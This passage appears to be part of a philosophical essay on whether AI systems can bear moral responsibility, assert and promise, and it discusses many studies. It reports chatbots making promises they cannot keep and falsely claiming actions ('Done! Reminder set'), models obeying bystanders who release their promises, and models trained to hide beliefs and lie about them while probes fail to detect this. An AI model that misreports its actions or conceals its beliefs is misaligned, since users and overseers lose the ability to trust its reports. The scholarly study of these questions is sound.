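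Philosophers call the kind of thought Marta lacks first-person or *de se* representation, from the Latin for "about oneself". Other information can't replace it. If two robots, C3PO and R2D2, knew every impersonal fact about their surroundings, including that C3PO was talking and R2D2 was beeping, neither could work out from these facts which robot it was. Their names wouldn't help, because a robot could know everything about the bearer of a name without knowing that the name was its own. For the same reason, a language model's fluent use of "I" is poor evidence that it can think of itself in the first person.

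Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller don't settle whether machines could have first-person representations. Some philosophers think these depend on conscious experience. If so, we can't tell whether machines could have them until we know what consciousness requires. Sebastián has proposed instead that the most basic first-person representations get their content from their role in helping an organism maintain itself. If he is right, a self-maintaining machine could have them, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no objection in principle to such a machine. Other philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. Semler cites their argument that companies can act without first-person representations.

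A well-known example from the philosopher John Perry suggests a more modest requirement. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. When he realised that he was that shopper, he stopped and dealt with the bag in his own trolley. Until then, nothing had linked what he knew about the messy shopper to how he handled his own trolley.

Suppose ten copies of a shopping program share a log, and a new entry records that copy 7 has ordered beef stock. If copy 7 cancels its own order in response, and the other copies leave theirs alone, copy 7 has a link of this kind. Thinking about oneself may involve more, but this is the link Marta needed to turn back. It is less clear what the link should connect in a language model, because thousands of conversations may use the same parameters at once without influencing one another. If a user complains in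 a new conversation about yesterday's advice, it is unclear whether they are talking to the thing that gave it.

### Does being designed undermine ownership?

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition rules out secretly implanted mechanisms, but developers give machines their dispositions openly. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue, in work that includes *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), that robots cannot be responsible even if they have all the other capacities that responsibility requires. A robot would still have its character because other agents designed it that way, which Hakli and Mäkelä consider too much like manipulation.

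Four cases by Derk Pereboom show how hard it is to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and he is moderately responsive to reasons. In the first, neuroscientists steer his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him rigorously to reason this way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world.

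Pereboom argues that no difference between one version of Plum and the next affects responsibility, and concludes that even the ordinary Plum isn't responsible. But someone who starts with the ordinary Plum could equally conclude that the programmed Plum is responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä need to identify a relevant difference between programming and upbringing to claim that people are responsible but robots aren't.

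Gudmunsen suggests that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if the "causal source" of its action is something another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor on which the action depends most reliably across changes in circumstances. If the neuroscientists programmed Plum well enough, he would have become selfish whatever school he went to. Ordinary parents have much less control. With the same parents, Ines might have become a butcher if she had made different friends or missed a certain book. On this test, most designed machines lack autonomy, but a machine could have it if its character came mainly from artificial evolution.

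This test has an odd implication for language models. Suppose a developer thoroughly trains a model to be honest, and the model also picks up an unintended habit of flattery. The developer's actions are the causal source of the honesty, but probably not of the flattery. So even if the model met every other condition, it could be to blame for its flattery but get no credit for its honesty. We don't treat people this way. If Ines's parents had set out to raise an honest daughter, and had been so good at it that hardly anything could have stopped them, she would still deserve credit for her honesty.

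It seems better to ask what an agent can now do with the commitments others have given it. Brainwashing undermines people's ownership of their beliefs largely because they can't reconsider them. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, points out that people also program one another through praise and blame. But this is "weak programming", which leaves a person able to change course, and Gogoshin cites Benjamin Matheson's argument that sufficiently complex robots could also be weakly programmed.

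A person can ask whether her parents were right about eating meat. If a trained system could question its developers' principles in the same way, and would give up any that turned out to have nothing in their favour, its training would not prevent the principles it kept from being its own. The developers could also be responsible for what the system does, just as parents who raise their son to be a thief share the blame for his thefts, though he is also to blame.

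### Being able to choose wrongly

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that any fully autonomous moral agent must be able to reconsider its principles, and so might reject good ones. In one example, a maintenance robot called MU14 finds a drunk and bad-tempered colleague, Frank, blocking a doorway. MU14 believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway, but that it would be morally wrong. To be praiseworthy for leaving him alone, MU14 must also believe that it is right to let this moral verdict guide its actions. It must accept the verdict for its own sake, rather than to avoid punishment.

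If reasoning can lead MU14 to this further belief, it can also lead MU14 to give it up. Moral rules are incomplete and sometimes conflict, and a clever robot might notice this quickly. It could then try to improve the rules, improvise where they give no guidance, or stop treating them as binding. Its designers could prevent this by making the rules impossible to question, but according to Podschwadek, the robot would then be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good.

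Podschwadek also assumes that an agent deserves praise only if it could have acted otherwise. Wolf's view gives a reason to doubt this, since it holds that Ines deserves praise for helping Clara even if she couldn't have let her down. Unlike the knife, Ines acts because she sees that Clara needs help. An agent could likewise be open to reasons against its principles without ever finding a good reason to give them up. But in practice every reasoner makes mistakes, so an agent that can discard bad principles will sometimes risk discarding good ones. Even if a praiseworthy agent needn't be able to choose wrongly, Podschwadek is probably right about the machines anyone could build.

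### Leaving moral questions to others

An agent could reduce this risk by letting other people answer its moral questions. Gudmunsen imagines a Moral Decision Machine that searches an enormous database of situations in which humans made moral decisions, finds one that matches its own situation in every relevant respect, and does what the human did. In a hostage crisis, for example, it would copy a negotiator who once faced a very similar hostage-taker. If the hostage-taker still refused to surrender, it would look for a new match, and might switch from a cautious negotiator's methods to an aggressive one's.

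Gudmunsen thinks this machine responds adequately to moral reasons, because the people it copies did, but isn't autonomous, because it always defers to them. In Hills's example of moral deference among people, Eleanor enjoys meat, but when a trustworthy friend tells her that eating it is wrong, she accepts this without thinking about it further.

Many philosophers feel that something is missing here. According to Hills, Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, so she might not see that eating chicken is wrong too. Others think the problem is that it is hard to know whose moral judgement to trust. Andreas Mogensen thinks the problem is that a moral belief someone adopts in this way doesn't express who she is. Gudmunsen uses Mogensen's explanation to conclude that the Moral Decision Machine can't be responsible for what it does.

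I think Gudmunsen overstates how well the machine responds to reasons. If someone filled the database with the decisions of Roman slave-owners, the machine would copy them just as faithfully. It responds to what people did in similar situations, which matches the moral reasons only if those people judged well. So the machine lacks moral understanding as well as autonomy.

More tentatively, Gudmunsen extends the worry to systems that learn from human feedback or human writing. But deferring to people means treating their word as decisive, whatever the other evidence, and one can learn from people without doing that. Ines learned about dairy farming from books, and most people first heard the word "unfair" from someone else. To find out whether a language model defers, we would have to see what it does when someone it normally relies on makes a moral claim that the other evidence contradicts.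 However, an unfeeling system would still have to defer to others about how bad pain feels.

### Can anyone fittingly blame a machine?

Suppose a shopping assistant orders Ines a loaf that contains whey and tells her it is vegan. She may well be angry, but that alone doesn't show that the assistant is responsible, since people also get angry at printers. For Gogoshin, responsible agency requires only the capacity to behave reliably in accordance with moral norms. Like Strawson, Gogoshin starts from how people hold one another responsible. Since people can't see one another's motives, they mostly judge behaviour. For instance, people often thank a helper who only wanted to impress onlookers.

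In Gogoshin's view, blame too works mainly by shaping behaviour. If a man breaks his promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch a match, his friend's resentment will hurt. Next time he may turn up to avoid that resentment, though that isn't why he ought to turn up. People need this sensitivity to praise and blame to learn to conform to moral norms. Gogoshin doesn't require it of machines, since they might become equally reliable through design or training.

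Gogoshin's standard is too low. If conforming to moral norms is enough, there is no important difference between Tom and Ines. People also care more about motives than Gogoshin allows. They infer motives from what others say and do, and they respond very differently to an accident and an act of contempt. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to conform to them, which would mean that the worst offenders aren't responsible.

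Even on this account, being responsible doesn't make a robot a suitable target for blame. Gogoshin concedes that a robot can't feel guilty, and that its victims might not be able to forgive it if they thought its remorse was a performance. The proposed solution is institutions that provide redress when a wrongdoer, human or artificial, can't.

According to Gogoshin, Daniel Tigard adopts David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) and argues that a machine could have one kind without the others, so he doesn't rely on a single threshold. The table applies the three kinds to the mislabelled loaf.

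| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | What Ines could ask about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Does the order reflect a settled tendency, such as putting price before ingredients? |
| Answerability | Evaluative judgement | Did it judge this loaf better than the others, and on what grounds? |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Did it give proper weight to what she wanted? |

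Tigard's approach fits the case better. Ines could reasonably ask the assistant to justify its choice, or decide that it is careless about ingredients, without resenting it. Resentment would be fitting only if the assistant were capable of the regard she expected. Véliz and Semler would disagree about whether such regard has to involve feeling. Semler thinks an unfeeling agent could deserve praise for doing the right thing, although there would be no point in praising it to make it happy.

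### The comparison with companies

People already hold some non-human agents, such as companies, to account. If a bakery had called the loaf vegan to increase sales, Ines could blame the company as well as whoever approved the label. The company could explain itself, refund her and change its procedures, though it has no feelings beyond those of its staff.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List argues that AI systems could be responsible on the same terms as companies. According to Gogoshin, List says a responsible entity must be able to make moral judgements about its options and act on them, get the information it needs to do so, and control what it chooses. A company might make such judgements through a compliance department or an ethics committee. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet these conditions too.

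But defenders of the consciousness requirement can point out, as Semler notes, that a compliance department consists of people, who know what it is like to be cheated. Gudmunsen adds that companies get their ability to respond to moral reasons from their members, while an AI system would have to get it some other way. So companies show that an agent can be accountable without feelings of its own, but not that it could be accountable if nobody involved had any.

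The company that runs the shopping assistant can answer for the loaf in the meantime. Its staff can understand why Ines is upset and apologise to her. They can also retrain the assistant, or withdraw it if it keeps making the same mistake.

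## Can a machine bind itself by an assertion or a promise?

When the shopping assistant told Ines that the loaf was vegan, it used words a person would use to make an assertion. Suppose it then writes, "I'll ask the bakery and tell you tomorrow." A person who wrote that would be making a promise. People take on many of their commitments just by saying such things, even when they don't mean them. If Ines's friend calls his soup vegan while knowing that it contains beef stock, he still has to defend the claim or take it back.

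Liberman (2020) offers an explanation of insincere promises in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*. On this theory, promising to do something expresses a resolution to do it. Resolving to do something commits you to doing it, other things being equal, and publicly expressing a resolution commits you in the same way, even if you don't have one. So a machine wouldn't need to have a resolution in order to promise, but it would need to be able to express one. An answering machine that plays "I'll ring you back" expresses its owner's resolution, not its own. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether they are more like the owner or the answering machine.

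### Taking part in norms

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to norms from taking part in them. Suppose you say "There is a tiger" after mistaking a large tabby cat for one. On this view, as on Brandom's, you have committed yourself to defending the claim. If a friend objects, you can look again or argue about what the word covers. Sometimes people dispute the norm itself, as when the US Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes, although biologists class them as fruit. An image-captioning program can learn to produce "There is a tiger" in the right conditions, but it doesn't offer norms as reasons or challenge them.

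Schlangen argues that greater accuracy would not remove a program's need for such disputes, because accuracy presupposes a single correct set of norms, and words like "weed" probably don't have one.

Schlangen concludes that organisations must answer for the programs they deploy. Anyone who asserts something has to face the consequences if it turns out to be unwarranted. A program can't "suffer the consequences", so it can't hold the commitment. But its users will treat its words much as they would a person's, and those who disagree will look for someone to take it up with, who has to be the organisation.

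Since 2022, chatbots have begun to defend their claims when users challenge them and to withdraw many that turn out to be wrong, so they at least make the conversational moves that Schlangen found missing. Schlangen (2025) still denies that they assert anything, arguing that assertion requires personhood and language models aren't persons. Schlangen points out that someone convinced that they do assert things could use the first premise to conclude that they are persons. To choose between these arguments, we would need an independent account of what makes a speaker a person.

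Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no improvement in language models could enable them to make commitments. The argument combines Brandom's scorekeeping with Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that words get their meaning from "language games", which are shared, rule-governed activities such as describing and joking. When people talk to a language model, only they keep score. They alone decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for acting on it, and the output has no standing in the conversation until someone takes it up. On this view, Ines can find out that the claim about the loaf is false, but the falsehood isn't the assistant's mistake, because the assistant never undertook a commitment.

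Fenoglio's test for undertaking a commitment is whether the speaker holds a position in a practice where others can challenge the speaker, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. Behaviour alone can't establish this, just as a woman's legal knowledge can't show that she is a judge, since someone has to appoint her. But people can create positions, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system. The system's capabilities would then matter, because it would have to be able to do what the position requires, as a judge has to be able to hear cases.

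### Sanctions as a condition

In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker can make assertions only if both its outputs have the function of describing things and those it deals with can sanction it for breaking the norms of assertion. In their view, a model fine-tuned for correctness can produce descriptions, but current chatbots can't be sanctioned.

Developers train chatbots on users' bad ratings, but this may not amount to sanctioning the chatbots. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. Even if every press made later readings more accurate, it would be odd to call this a sanction, or to say that the thermometer had asserted anything, because the thermometer can't recognise the press as a response to a mistake or protest that the reading was right.

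A company can do both through its staff. A fine sets back its aims even though it feels no pain, so being open to sanctions doesn't obviously require feeling. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) suggests that a rational software agent would put more resources into goals for which others could sanction it, and that it could point to mitigating circumstances when it failed. Such an agent, if built, would be more like the company than the thermometer in this respect.

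A speaker doesn't have to be actually exposed to sanctions to bind itself. An absolute monarch whom nobody dares to criticise can still break a promise. More plausibly, the speaker must be able to understand a sanction as a response to what it did, and to see that the sanction would be fair.

Some philosophers look for a status between asserting and making noises. *Chatting with Bots* calls chatbots "proto-assertors". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers a defender of language models who concedes that the models have no beliefs or intentions, calls their output "quasi-assertion", and asks what difference this makes to the audience. Airport passengers can apparently learn of a gate change from a computer's loudspeaker announcement just as they can from an employee's. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless,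 but that people can gain knowledge from them through a kind of make-believe.

These proposals explain learning from machines better than they explain commitment. If the gate announcement is wrong and the passengers miss their flight, they will want someone to put things right. Even if a make-believe assertion can inform them, a make-believe promise of compensation doesn't entitle them to any money.

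### Could a machine follow the norms of assertion?

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are more open to machine assertion. In their example, an imaginary program called SmartCredit gives Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. They ask what would make this output a claim that Lucie is a high risk, and whether the program could take a stand on that claim. Philosophers have explained assertion by its causes, its effects, the norms that govern it or the commitments that go with it. Cappelen and Dever list five candidate norms and leave whether a machine could follow them as a research project. They expect current theories to turn out to be too closely modelled on human beings.

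The table gives provisional answers for a system that can look things up.

| Norm: assert something only if ... | What the system could do | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| it is true | Check the claim against sources | No speaker can check truth except through evidence |
| you have warrant for it | Withhold claims that its sources don't support | Whether it treats a source as support or just repeats it |
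| you know it | Withhold claims unless its method is reliable | Whether it has beliefs, if knowledge requires them |
| you believe that you know it | Estimate whether its answer is right, and speak only above some threshold | Whether such an estimate is a belief about itself |
| you rationally believe that you know it | Revise the estimate when the evidence changes | Whether the revision responds to the quality of the evidence |

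The norm of warrant is the easiest for a machine to follow. If the assistant calls a loaf vegan when the label supports this and, when the label is missing, says it can't tell, the norm seems to guide it. By contrast, an assistant that called every loaf vegan would conform to the norm of truth whenever the shop happened to stock only vegan bread. The last two norms require a speaker to assess its own knowledge. Fenoglio cites research in which language models showed some ability to do this, but doesn't think this ability amounts to undertaking commitments.

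Cappelen and Dever also quote the philosopher John MacFarlane's commitment theory, on which someone who asserts a claim commits herself to withdrawing it on any future occasion if it is shown to be untrue. Every assertion therefore includes something like a promise about the future. A chatbot can withdraw a claim later in the same conversation, but if it carries nothing over to the next one, it can't withdraw on Thursday what it told Ines on Monday. On this theory, such a chatbot can only partly make the commitment that an assertion requires.

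### A promise as a record

Ethical guidance for chatbots needs some account of promises. If Ines breaks a promise to Clara, she has still made one, which is why Clara can complain. This is a problem for *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which ties the validity of a promise to whether the speaker honours it. Computer scientists who design systems of interacting programs separate making a promise from keeping it by treating the commitment as a record that changes state. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) draw on this tradition in *Empty Commitments* and write a commitment as ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩, where the debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time δ, unless the release ρ occurs.

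Suppose the assistant tells Ines on Monday, "If oat milk drops below £1.50 by six on Friday, I'll order two cartons before then." The assistant is the debtor, Ines is the creditor, the price drop is the condition, and ordering the cartons is the action.

| Time | Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The assistant makes the promise | Conditional |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | The price falls to £1.40 | Active, so the assistant owes Ines the order |
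| Wednesday, 11:05 | The assistant orders two cartons | Discharged |

If the assistant still hadn't ordered anything by six on Friday, the record would show a violation. If the price had never fallen, the commitment would have expired without one. Ines could also cancel it on Tuesday by telling the assistant to forget the milk.

Tom has no standing to cancel a promise made to someone else. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether language models respect this rule in scripted workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they were made to had released them, while larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models reinstated a promise when a bystander told them to. Telling the models the rule about standing stopped them from deferring to the wrong people, but to avoid other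 errors they needed to know the promise's current state, which a model can track in its own ledger.

People can use such records to find out what went wrong. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes tracing causal responsibility through chains of promises that depend on one another. If the assistant missed the offer because the shop failed to supply the up-to-date price list it had promised, the shop would be at fault.

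The record doesn't cover what happens after a violation. Cranefield and Oren draw on research about human institutions, in which the accountable party explains what it did, answers questions about it and then receives a judgement. The outcome may be a sanction, compensation, a correction of the error or a guarantee that it won't happen again. A programmer could add fields for all of these to the record.

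The normative part is harder to add. *A static theory of promises* (2008) starts from the idea that promises help people form expectations, and it allows an intelligent agent to promise on behalf of a tool. But an expectation isn't an obligation, since Ines's promise bound her even if Clara didn't expect her to turn up. The record also looks the same if Rupert's assistant promises to order poison for his aunt. A debtor that responded to reasons would see that this promise creates no duty, whereas a program that acts on every active entry would place the order.

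### Promises that nothing can keep

Tang and colleagues studied a more basic defect, which is that chatbots make promises they have no means of keeping. A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" often won't run again until the user sends another message. They call a promise an empty commitment if the promised action is due after the current turn and nothing in the system's tools or surrounding software could carry it out. Promises that wait for the user's next message, such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", aren't empty commitments, because the system will run again then.

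A promise can be empty in three ways:

- **Capability:** the system has no means of doing the thing, as when it promises an email but has no email tool.
- **Timing:** the system won't be running when it has to act, and it can't schedule anything.
- **Delegation:** someone else would have to act, and the system has no way to ask them.

Besides making empty promises, the system may claim to have done something that it hasn't ("Done! Reminder set"), or it may have the right tool and promise to act without using it. The study's failure rate is the share of responses with any of these problems.

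Tang and colleagues tested four small open-weight models: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. They wrote or collected 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and gave them to each model in five set-ups, which produced 23,440 responses. The set-ups varied in whether the model acted as a general assistant or as customer support for an energy company, and in whether its instructions stated when the system would run and what it would remember. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, identified the promises without seeing which tools were available. For most of these promises, fixed rules then determined whether they could be kept.

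The table shows the results for the general assistant when the instructions didn't describe the system's limits.

| Set-up | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass tasks to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2 per cent of responses contained an empty promise and 8.7 per cent a false claim of having acted. The empty-commitment rate, the share of the system's promises about later action that are empty, is 100 per cent in that set-up by definition. Each added tool removed only the failures it addressed. With a scheduler, hardly any promises failed because of timing, but 32.1 per cent were still empty because the system lacked the capability to keep them.

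These figures are probably somewhat too high. Two people labelled a sample of the responses, and they often judged a response to be a refusal or a question when the automatic check had counted it as an empty promise. Discounting all such disagreements leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5 per cent without tools. The researchers also wrote about half the requests, and these led to failures more often than those taken from real voice commands. In nearly 50,000 chatbot exchanges from 2023 and 2024, few users asked the chatbot to do anything later. The check flagged only 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies, and people confirmed 7 of the 49 they examined.

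GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the smaller models when Tang and colleagues tested it separately. Without tools, it failed in 4.4 per cent of responses. The rate was low mostly because the model said what it couldn't do, and it never falsely claimed to have acted. When it had a scheduler, it failed to use it for only 1.2 per cent of the relevant promises. But it also judged its own answers, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

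The researchers tried three remedies on the smaller models: stating the facts about the system in its instructions, adding orders to use the right tool or else decline, and having the model rewrite any reply that the check flagged. The changes below are in percentage points. A wrongful refusal is one where the system could have done what the user asked.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongful refusals with a scheduler |
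|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Giving orders | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Rewriting flagged replies | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting worked best, but it only removed the unsupported promise from the reply. It didn't set the reminder.

### Using the words and undertaking the commitment

Tang and colleagues follow the philosopher John Searle in holding that a promise presupposes the ability to keep it. Even so, a promise can bind someone who is unable to keep it. Suppose Ines promises to drive Clara's van on Saturday, forgetting that her licence has expired. She has still given her word, and when she discovers the problem she should apologise and look for another driver.

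The chatbot without a scheduler, by contrast, isn't running at nine the next morning, so it can't notice its failure or try to put it right. It can apologise if the user comes back to the same conversation to complain, but otherwise nothing in the system corresponds to the readiness to do better that Bilgrami requires. This is due more to the set-up than to the model, since the same parameters can be part of a system that keeps its promises if a scheduler is added. So we can't tell whether a language model is able to promise until we know what software surrounds it.

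Using the right tool isn't enough for a commitment, since an alarm clock can go off at nine without having committed itself to anything. The study checked only that the model had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for nine in the evening instead of nine in the morning would have passed. To commit itself, the system would also have to treat the user's claim on it as a reason, for instance by setting a new reminder if it found that the old one had the wrong time.

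### Who owes the customer a call?

When the models played customer support without tools, 27.3 per cent of their promises were empty because they depended on other people, as in "A colleague will call you back today". For the general assistant, the figure was 1.3 per cent. On the usual formal theory, one agent can't directly commit another. But a company that lets an assistant deal with its customers invites them to rely on what the assistant tells them, much as it does with a receptionist. Butlin and Viebahn describe machine outputs that serve as "proxy assertions" for human agents, and promises could work similarly.

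Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that the commitments people take on in speech are directed, meaning that they hold between the speaker and the person addressed. A proxy who never spoke to the customer therefore can't take the speaker's place. Löhr argues that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so we must either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

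The objection is weaker for companies than it looks. A company can owe a particular customer a call because its receptionist promised one, even if no manager has heard of that customer. Löhr's gap is more troubling when no organisation is responsible for what the machine says. If Ines ran a downloaded model on her own laptop and it promised to remind her about Clara's move, she would be its only operator and would have nobody to complain to.

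The energy company has no such excuse, because it can give the assistant a way to pass requests to its staff. In the study, this eliminated the empty promises about what colleagues would do. If the company doesn't do this, it should stop the assistant from promising calls and phone the customers who are already waiting for one.

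## Can a commitment be identified from behaviour alone?

A company's records can show whether its assistant made the calls it promised, but not whether the assistant was committed to making them. In a January 2026 preprint, Fleig-Goldstein proposes an experimental test for commitment. A tester makes a goal harder or easier to achieve and checks whether the system keeps doing as well as it can. If it does, Fleig-Goldstein concludes that the system is committed to that goal, whatever is going on inside it.

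### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A more direct method would be to examine the system's internals. If a normative commitment is a belief about what one ought to do, finding that belief in a system would show that the system has the commitment. Fleig-Goldstein thinks this will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future and cites two papers on the difficulty of reading beliefs from language models.

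As a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes on a model Meta released that year. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of a set of scientific statements, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Even after training on the original statements and on negated statements about companies, they got no more than 60 per cent right.

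Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method that needs no labelled examples. It looks for a pattern in the activations that gives opposite results for a statement and its negation. The method was right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, usually because it had just learned to detect which sentences contained a negation.

More varied training might fix these errors, but people could still train a probe only on statements whose truth they already know. Most of those are also commonly believed, so the probe may learn to detect common belief instead of truth. Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Suppose a woman predicts whether share prices will rise by asking her uncle, who is always wrong, and assuming the opposite. She gets her information from him, but her predictions aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't act on them. Similarly, a pattern in the activations is a candidate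 for a belief only if the model uses it.

The other paper starts from a model's output. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define a model's credence, or strength of belief, by how likely it is to say yes. For a claim p, let as(p) be the total probability of answers that assent when someone asks whether p, and ds(p) the total probability of answers that dissent. Then:

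cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose someone asks a model whether a soup is vegan. If the model gives a probability of 0.54 to "yes", "sure" and similar answers, 0.06 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.40 to evasive answers, its credence that the soup is vegan is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.9.

Hofweber and colleagues also ask whether such credences are subject to norms. Suppose the same model has a credence of 0.3 that the soup is *not* vegan, so that its two credences add up to 1.2. They see no mistake in this if developers have trained the model only to predict text, because the text contradicts itself. But if developers have also trained it to be truthful, it ought to be coherent. One measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0:

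| Credence that the soup is vegan, and that it isn't | Inaccuracy if it is vegan | Inaccuracy if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whatever is in the soup. For any incoherent credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at truth has a reason to avoid incoherence.

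Fleig-Goldstein objects that Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence works only if the model's sole aim is to report the truth. If it aims to spare a cook's feelings, a high probability of "yes" shows what it is likely to say, not what it believes. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their definition covers only "revealed belief" and fails for models that can lie.

### Has recent work made beliefs easier to read?

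Researchers have made some progress since then. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) took a probe trained on plain text and applied it to statements in a chat format. The probe ranked a true statement above a false one in 92 per cent of comparisons for one model and 99 per cent for another, but it may still be tracking how likely a statement sounds. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used synthetic documents to train models on false claims, and standard probes then classified these claims as true. Probes designed to be harder to fool could distinguish all but the most plausible of the claims from true statements. So two probes may give opposite results about whether a model believes something, and it isn't obvious which to trust.

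Patterns in a model's answers offer another kind of evidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asked each model many different questions about the same cases. For highly capable models, a single hidden number representing the strength of a belief predicted the answers fairly well, and the models' stated probabilities were a good guide to that number. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable models also come closer to updating their credences as probability theory requires. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence, though small adjustments usually restored it.

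Other papers study how beliefs guide action. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines beliefs by their effect on behaviour, whether or not they are correct. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate what an agent in a grid believes about its position, a key and a door, so that researchers can compare these beliefs with its moves.

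None of these methods yet works well on a model that conceals what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to act on a belief and deny having it. One model assumed that every user was female. When a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb, but when the same user asked whether it thought they were male or female, it replied that it had no information. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities reached a typical accuracy of 81 to 85 per cent on models that had only been told to lie, but 50 to 65 per cent on the models trained to lie, where 50 is chance. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82 per cent, but partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't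 support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may be useful alongside other evidence.

Fleig-Goldstein's prediction that this will stay infeasible is stronger than his sources support. Levinstein and Herrmann call the existence of beliefs in language models a largely empirical question and recommend developing better probes. But he is right that it is infeasible now, because the detectors do worst on systems that might be faking their commitments, which are the kind we would want to examine. In the French translation, the model's behaviour was better evidence than its descriptions of itself.

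Some philosophers, following Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to predict and explain its behaviour. Fleig-Goldstein finds this view attractive, but points out that it doesn't tell us which behaviour would show a commitment. His own account is meant to.

### Doing one's best as conditions change

Suppose a program has to pick out vegan products, and its memory limits how many words on a packet it can take in. It could use any of these strategies (the figures are invented):

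| Strategy | Memory needed | Products judged correctly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a vegan logo | 5 words | 70 |
| Read the allergy warning | 20 words | 80 |
| Read the full list of ingredients | 200 words | 98 |

Fleig-Goldstein's framework has four elements, and he thinks a tester can set or observe all of them. The strategy is the program's observable behaviour. The tester chooses the goal, which is to pick out vegan products, and the environment, which is a shelf of packets. The constraints are the material facts that impede the program's performance, such as its limited memory.

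A system is resource-rational if it uses the best strategy its constraints allow. If the program can hold only 50 words in memory, it should read the allergy warning, although it will then miss beef stock and gelatine. A program that could hold 300 words but still read only the warning would not be resource-rational.

However, something about the program must keep it from switching, and that counts as a further constraint. Relative to both its memory and this further constraint, the program *is* doing its best. So every system is resource-rational relative to some set of constraints. The tester has to identify the material fact responsible for the mistake, not just describe the program as one that makes this kind of mistake. Fleig-Goldstein is interested in how constrained a system is and what happens when its constraints change.

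A tester could remove a constraint by increasing the program's memory from 50 words to 300, and see whether it starts reading the ingredients. Or she could add one by cutting its memory to 10 words. The program should then fall back on the logo, but it might instead keep trying to read the warning and get stuck halfway. Fleig-Goldstein calls the capacity to stay resource-rational through such changes meta-reflection. Meta-reflection is unbounded if the system stays resource-rational whichever constraint the tester changes, and bounded if it does so for only some constraints. Despite the name, it doesn't require conscious thought.

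The link between behaviour and commitment may hold in only one direction. Most people who know long multiplication can use the same method on much larger numbers if they have paper, but they may be unable to go on without it.

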